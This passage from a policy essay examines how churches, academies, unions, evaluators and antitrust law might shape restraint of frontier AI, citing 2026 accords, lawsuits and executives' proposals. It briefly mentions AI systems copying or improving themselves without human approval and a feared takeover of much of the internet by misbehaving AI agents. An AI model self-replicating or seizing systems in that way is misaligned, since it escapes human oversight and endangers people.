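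American lawmakers have less text to work from. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). For now it is closer to a pronouncement than a law, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of it as "police yourselves".

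AI companies are also proposing the laws that would regulate them. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators working inside each company, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the proposals are bad. Academies and professional societies could test them, and could draft alternatives that no company has a stake in.

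### Private channels

Pugwash was useful partly because Soviet scientists could take an argument to leaders who listened to them. The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which since 2023 has brought Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers together with Chinese ones, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. The agreement has not obviously slowed anyone down. Two and a half years later, Amodei wrote that progress had sped up mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors.

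Outsiders cannot yet tell whether these talks have reached China's leaders. The lack of evidence is only a weak sign that they haven't, because historians could not document much of Pugwash's effect on Soviet policy until the archives opened in the 1990s.

Sharing safety methods may be harder than talking. Hatz describes a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing, which found that sharing complex technologies required close contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Many AI safety methods are complex, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Governments have begun with something simpler. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

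### Organisation building

Hollywood's screenwriters used their existing union to set limits on AI. In 2023 they struck for nearly five months and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The union already had members, dues and the power to stop production, so it could limit how one industry used AI, though not what AI companies built.

No mass organisation yet does for frontier AI what Catholic unions or Christian democratic parties did for labour and welfare. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, has held protests in several countries but is small. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political committee opposed to strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from investors and industry figures. Congregations are already organised but have no obvious task. The nuns who ran nurseries reduced the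 cost of having children, but it is hard to think of a service a parish could offer that would make an AI laboratory more careful.

METR and similar evaluators have a clearer task. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access much like an employee's. Like the factory inspectors of 1833, these evaluators are few but can report what they see. However, they enter laboratories by invitation, without the legal right of entry that the inspectors had.

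### Pronouncement

The bishops of 1983 needed millions of Catholics to hear them, and most didn't. A pronouncement on frontier AI could work by reaching far fewer people, because a few executives decide what to train next and most of them read about the subject constantly. Messages from within the industry may reach them more easily than statements from churches. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. Two months later Amodei made a similar argument, and the heads of rival companies responded favourably.

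It is unclear whether the employees influenced him. Four chatbot subscribers suing the companies say the coordination began to take shape with the July statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If so, the statement was unusually influential, but the plaintiffs have a reason to describe separate events as one plan.

### Rivalry, speed, victims and verification

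Rival states can still restrain themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences. According to research cited by Hatz, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting the weapons. The same research suggests that the Baruch Plan failed because it looked like a way to preserve an American advantage. Beijing may well see Amodei's proposed slowdown the same way, since he presents it as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead and wants to keep export controls on China.

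Past limits took years to set up. Almost two years passed between the biologists' letter and NIH's guidelines, and governments took twelve years after Hiroshima to set up the IAEA. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet. Even if he is wrong by years, an institution that starts from nothing might be ready too late. Bodies that already have rules, staff or a draft have a large advantage.

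Norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the cause is easy to see. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, had not yet caused mass deaths, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in. But AI does have individual victims. Parents have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of their teenage children, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, after some of those cases became public. Churches may therefore find it easier to win limits that protect children than limits on the most capable models.

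Limits on verification determined which tests the 1963 ban covered, and clinical researchers mostly obeyed the part of the registration rule that editors could check. AI is harder to observe. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. Some researchers whose work Hatz reviews are more hopeful and propose counting chips. But chips don't give off detectable radiation as nuclear tests do, and copying a finished model takes few of them. Evaluators working inside AI companies could see more, as supervisors who work inside large banks do.

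### Antitrust law

Few companies build frontier AI, which should make restraint easier to arrange. But it also makes restraint legally risky, because agreements among leading rivals draw particular suspicion under competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his call to slow down and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Six days later, the four subscribers filed their suit, arguing that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

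The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and an OpenAI executive then confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to stop the coordination.

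The suit may well fail, because public agreement that everyone should slow down is not a promise to do so, and a court may want evidence that the companies held something back. But defending such a case is expensive, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep their clients out of safety talks. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. So the companies could seek a binding law together, but without one each would have to slow down alone and risk losing customers.

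In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule in the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics that banned members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would produce unsafe buildings, but the court held that antitrust law does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. Courts could reject a safety defence of a joint slowdown in AI development for the same reason.

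AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, but they are unlikely to get it soon. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of the industry agree, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

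Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). For example, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, though a favourable answer does not prevent private suits like *Buist*.

Antitrust law leaves outside bodies some freedom that AI companies lack. A pope or an academy doesn't compete with OpenAI and can urge every company to adopt the same limit. An outsider could still run into antitrust problems by collecting promises from each company on condition that its rivals promised too. Much of unions' ordinary activity is exempt, so staff who jointly refused to do certain work through a union would face less antitrust risk than employers who agreed to stop that work, but few AI researchers belong to a union.

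### The case for more influence, and for less

| Mechanism | What past successes relied on | What frontier AI offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeping | Grants, licences and publication that people needed | Few chip suppliers, large buyers | No church or academy controls either, and a released model escapes the gate |
| Withdrawal | Few people able to do the work, all known to one another | Scarce staff whom companies compete to hire | AI writes much of the code, and companies can't safely agree to stop |
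| Rule drafting | Lawmakers who lacked technical knowledge | New laws that need detailed standards | Companies can afford to write more of the text |
| Private channel | Scientists whom leaders trusted | Regular talks between Western and Chinese researchers | Evidence of access to leaders, and trust to share methods |
| Organisation building | Unions, hospitals and parties with members and money | Evaluators inside some companies | A legal right to enter, and a mass membership |
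| Pronouncement | A large audience, or officials who feared one | A few executives who follow the debate closely | A cost for agreeing and then doing nothing |

The first reason to expect these bodies to have more influence over AI is that the heads of leading AI companies now say publicly that they want limits, whereas Elbert Gary, the head of US Steel, never asked churchmen to help him shorten the working day. Support from inside an industry has mattered before. John Fielden, who carried the Ten Hours Act through the Commons, owned mills. A law that binds every company also removes most of the antitrust problem. Crises can also briefly widen what politicians will consider, as the atomic bomb did between 1944 and 1951, so a body with a workable text ready could achieve more in a few months than in the previous decade.

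The opposite argument is that the companies still take the lead. They choose which clergy to consult and which evaluators to admit, and they propose the rules. Moral authorities would then lend respectability to decisions the companies had already made, and would have nothing to withhold if the companies changed their minds. Without legislation, this seems the stronger argument, given that Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted less than seven years.
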